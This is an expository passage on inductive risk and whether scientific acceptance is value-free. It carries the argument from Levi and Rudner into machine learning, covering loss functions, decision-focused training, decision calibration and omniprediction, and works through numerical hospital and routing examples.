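Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses but can do so without making ethical judgements. In *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) recounts Levi's 1960 argument that a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical objective, in which case there is no practical harm to weigh. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) added that scientists can use modern statistical methods without equating accepting a hypothesis with acting on it.

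Levi replaced the practical losses with a trade-off between getting an informative answer and avoiding a false one. Seidenfeld describes the resulting rule in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. If a question has k possible answers, the scientist chooses a degree of boldness b between 0 and 1, rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k, and accepts that the truth is among the rest.

Suppose four diseases could explain a patient's symptoms, with probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. With b = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.1, and the scientist rejects only the last disease. With b = 0.8 the cut-off is 0.2, and the scientist rejects the last two. Neither calculation uses the harm done by treating or not treating the patient.

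Under the same rule, a scientist can accept a diagnosis that is probably false. If the probabilities are 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 and b is 1, the scientist accepts the first disease, although there is a 72% chance that it is wrong. Acceptance in this sense is no reason to prescribe anything, so the rule keeps ethics out of acceptance partly by making acceptance matter less. Audi also separates what to accept from what to do. A scientist may accept that a drug is harmless, keep testing it, and oppose its general use in the meantime. In Audi's view, Rudner never showed that the standard for acceptance has to be moral.

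Levi's account weakens Rudner's conclusion without restoring Jeffrey's, because the evidence doesn't determine b. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, still defend science without social values, on grounds of reliability. Critics of models face a choice like Levi's when they pick a proper scoring rule, because the data don't determine which rule to use, but the reasons for preferring one need not be ethical.

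### Inductive risk in machine learning

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the idea to machine learning and argues that values enter the design of learning programs as well as the data and the final decisions. In one of her examples, we would accept more mistakes from a program that recognises human shapes if it switched on an office light than if it steered a car.

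That example concerns the decision to use a trained model, but Sterkenburg also finds both kinds of reason in the step where a program learns from data. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, for every learning method there are possible populations on which it is very likely to do badly. Engineers therefore have to build in assumptions about their problem, but they can base these on knowledge of the subject. For example, the designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere.

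Other choices had no such basis. The usual training method can't directly minimise the number of misread digits, so the designers minimised squared error, which was convenient but not the only reasonable substitute. Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the learning step from the choice of problem, which includes the choice of a loss, and he doesn't conclude that the learning step is free of values.

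*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to test scores, using the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict people's life outcomes in which the predictions were poor. If we wrongly conclude from this that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make better policy. If we wrongly conclude that they are easy to predict, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were supposed to help. A score can be calculated without considering these consequences, but they matter when someone decides what the score is good enough to establish.

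### A straight line that has to be wrong somewhere

Three equally large groups of patients have measurements x of 0, 1 and 2, and their true risks of a disease are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. A hospital wants to predict the risk from x with a straight line, but no line passes through all three points.

| Measurement x | True risk | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
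| 2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Line A has the smallest total squared error of any line, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06, compared with 0.1725 for line B. Line A therefore also has the lowest expected Brier loss.

Suppose that at one hospital a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for treatment at 0.2. Going by the true risks, it should treat only the patients with x = 2. Line A leads it to treat those with x = 1 as well, while line B gets every decision right. At a second hospital the two mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. It too should treat only the patients with x = 2, but this time line A is right and line B leads it to treat nobody. These are the average losses per patient, with a false alarm counting as 1:

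| | Line A | Line B | True risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

No straight line can serve both hospitals if its values must be probabilities. On any line, the value at x = 2 is twice the value at x = 1, minus the value at x = 0. Since probabilities can't be negative, a value of at most 0.2 at x = 1 means a value of at most 0.4 at x = 2, which is too low for the second hospital.

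Whether A or B is the better model therefore depends on the costs. A critic who prefers A because of its Brier loss is using a standard that leads to worse decisions at the first hospital. But the critic can tell that both lines are wrong without knowing the costs, since patients with x = 1 have a risk of 0.1 and neither line predicts that. The true risks would serve both hospitals well.

This conflict is also easy to repair. Each line gives a different value to each of the three groups. The hospital could therefore recover the true risks by replacing each value with the observed frequency of disease in that group, though the result would no longer be a straight line.

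Recalibration isn't always enough. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give an example with two measurements between 0.1 and 1, in which the true risk is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). With a threshold t, a hospital should treat a patient when

(1 − t) · x₁ > t · x₂.

At t = 0.5 this compares x₁ with x₂, and at t = 0.2 it compares 4x₁ with x₂, so the best linear score weights the measurements differently for each threshold. Suppose a hospital uses the score for t = 0.5, which is x₁ − x₂. One patient has measurements of 0.1 and 0.3, and another has 0.8 and 1.0. Both score −0.2, but their risks are 0.25 and 0.44. A hospital with a threshold of 0.3 should treat only the second, but no recalibration of the score can distinguish the two patients.

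### Training for one decision

If only one decision matters, engineers can train the model for that decision. In Bayesian statistics, for example, the exact distribution is often too complicated to compute, so statisticians use a simpler one. In 2011, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani proposed choosing the simpler distribution based on the decisions it leads to rather than its general closeness to the exact one.

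Elmachtoub and Grigas later applied the idea to planning problems such as choosing a route. Their training loss is

(real cost of the decision that the prediction leads to) − (real cost of the best decision).

Suppose two routes take 30 and 40 minutes. One model predicts 38 and 36 minutes, so its user takes the slower route and loses 10 minutes. Another predicts 10 and 60 minutes, so its user takes the faster route. The second model has ten times the squared error but a lower decision loss, measured here in minutes lost. This loss jumps when a small change in the predictions changes the decision, so it is hard to minimise directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore trained on a smoother convex loss that is never below it.

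The drawback appears when the user wants to know something else. A traveller whose train leaves in 20 minutes would learn from the first model that neither route is fast enough. If they relied on the second model's prediction of 10 minutes, they would go to the station and miss the train.

In the straight-line example, training for a threshold of 0.2 would correctly rank line B above line A. But it would rank B no higher than a line through 0, 0.19 and 0.38, because the two lead to identical decisions. The values only have to fall on the correct side of 0.2 and no longer have to estimate risks. If the hospital's costs change and the threshold moves to 0.5, the hospital has to retrain the model on the data.

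Some of the lost information can't be recovered from the model's output. Gopalan and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The best single prediction is the mean, 0.54, under squared error, and the median, about 0.83, under absolute error. (The paper mistakenly gives the mean as 0.45.) Someone who has only one of these numbers can't work out the other.

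### Probabilities that serve many decisions

Correct probabilities would serve every user, but no one can expect to learn them exactly. Two lines of research therefore concern how accurate probabilities must be for a particular range of decisions.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from a demanding kind of calibration for problems with several classes. It requires that, among all inputs given the same class probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies. The data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes. They propose an alternative, decision calibration, which requires only that, for a chosen set of decision-makers, the average loss calculated from the model's probabilities matches the average loss they incur.

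Line A fails this test at the first hospital. Based on Line A's predictions, the hospital would expect an average loss of (0 + 0.7 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.37, but the real loss is 0.53.

Decision calibration also guarantees something about the decisions themselves. Take a user who applies the best rule for their own utility to the model's probabilities, and compare it with the best rule for another utility in the set. Then

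real loss of own rule = predicted loss of own rule ≤ predicted loss of other rule = real loss of other rule.

Both equalities come from decision calibration. The inequality holds because the user's own rule is by definition the best one under the model's probabilities. The user therefore can't do better by borrowing another user's rule, although some rule outside the set might be better.

A model can satisfy this and still have wrong probabilities. Suppose the patient has either a viral infection or one of three bacterial ones, and the model gives the bacterial infections 0.2 each when their real frequencies are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A doctor deciding only whether to prescribe an antibiotic that cures all three needs just their total probability, and the model's total of 0.6 is correct. If a better drug for one of the three becomes available, the doctor also needs the probability of that infection,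 which the model has wrong.

If the set contains every possible decision-maker, decision calibration is equivalent to the original, demanding kind of calibration. Decision calibration is practical when each decision-maker chooses from a limited number of actions. In tests on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, Zhao and colleagues' correction led to better decisions than existing methods. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) continues the search for practical methods.

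Gopalan and colleagues make a different comparison. They had in mind a model that predicts a disease such as COVID-19, whose users might be deciding whether someone can go for a walk or go to work in a nursing home. The people who train the model may not know all of these uses, and some of the treatments may not exist yet. Normally an engineer would train a separate model for each loss. Gopalan and colleagues ask for a single predictor f that does about as well as all of those models. Given a family of losses and a class C of rival models, f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, there is a function k such that

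average loss of k(f(x)) ≤ lowest average loss of any model in C + δ,

where δ is a small allowance. The function k turns a probability into an action. It depends on the loss but requires no further data, much like a hospital's threshold.

The true probabilities always pass this test, with δ = 0. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a much weaker property, multicalibration, is enough for a large family of losses. Collect all the inputs to which the predictor gives the same probability, and let that probability be the real frequency of the outcome among them. Within each such group, the output c(x) of every rival model must have almost no remaining connection with the outcome y:

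|Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α.

In the straight-line example, a predictor that gives everyone a risk of 0.3 is calibrated, because 30% of patients have the disease. But it isn't multicalibrated with respect to straight lines, because the covariance of x and the disease is 0.2. A predictor that separates the patients with x = 2 from the others gives risks of 0.1 and 0.7, and the covariance within each group is zero.

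The proof considers one group at a time. A rival may choose different actions for different members. The proof replaces these actions with two averages, one over the members who turn out to have the disease and one over those who don't. If the loss is convex, this cannot increase the rival's average loss. But if the covariance is nearly zero, the two averages are almost equal, so the rival does hardly any better than someone who takes one action for the whole group. The best single action depends only on the group's frequency of disease, which the predictor gives.

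*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) restates omniprediction in terms close to decision calibration, by comparing each decision rule's loss on real outcomes with its loss on outcomes drawn from the model. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) extends omniprediction to predictions made one at a time as new data arrive.

The guarantee requires the loss to be convex and not to change too sharply with the action. These conditions still cover squared error, logistic loss and treatment decisions in which one mistake is worse than the other. Engineers also need a learning method for C that does slightly better than guessing whenever some model in C does well. The omnipredictor usually can't belong to C itself, and the two hospitals came into conflict because they insisted that the model be a straight line.

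The guarantee is also limited because it compares the predictor only with the rivals in C. Suppose the true risks at x = 0, 1 and 2 were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. A predictor that gives everyone the average risk of 0.233 would be multicalibrated with respect to straight lines, because x has zero covariance with the disease. No straight line would do better under any of the permitted losses, but the predictor would miss the high-risk group at x = 1.

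Even a yes-or-no rule based on a line could beat it. If a miss counts as a loss of 3 and a false alarm as 1, the threshold is 0.25, and the hospital would treat nobody and have an average loss of 0.70. Treating everyone with x of at least 1 would reduce the loss to 0.57. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration for a class of models gives no guarantee against rules that apply cut-offs to those models. The covariance test would reveal the fault if the hospital included such rules in C, but the hospital would have to think of them before training.

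This preserves a limited form of Jeffrey's division of labour. The doctor and the vet can use the same probability with their own loss functions, which the person who supplies the probability doesn't need to know. But that person still has to choose which rival rules and kinds of loss the guarantee should cover, which is hard to do well without some idea of who will use the probabilities and what for.
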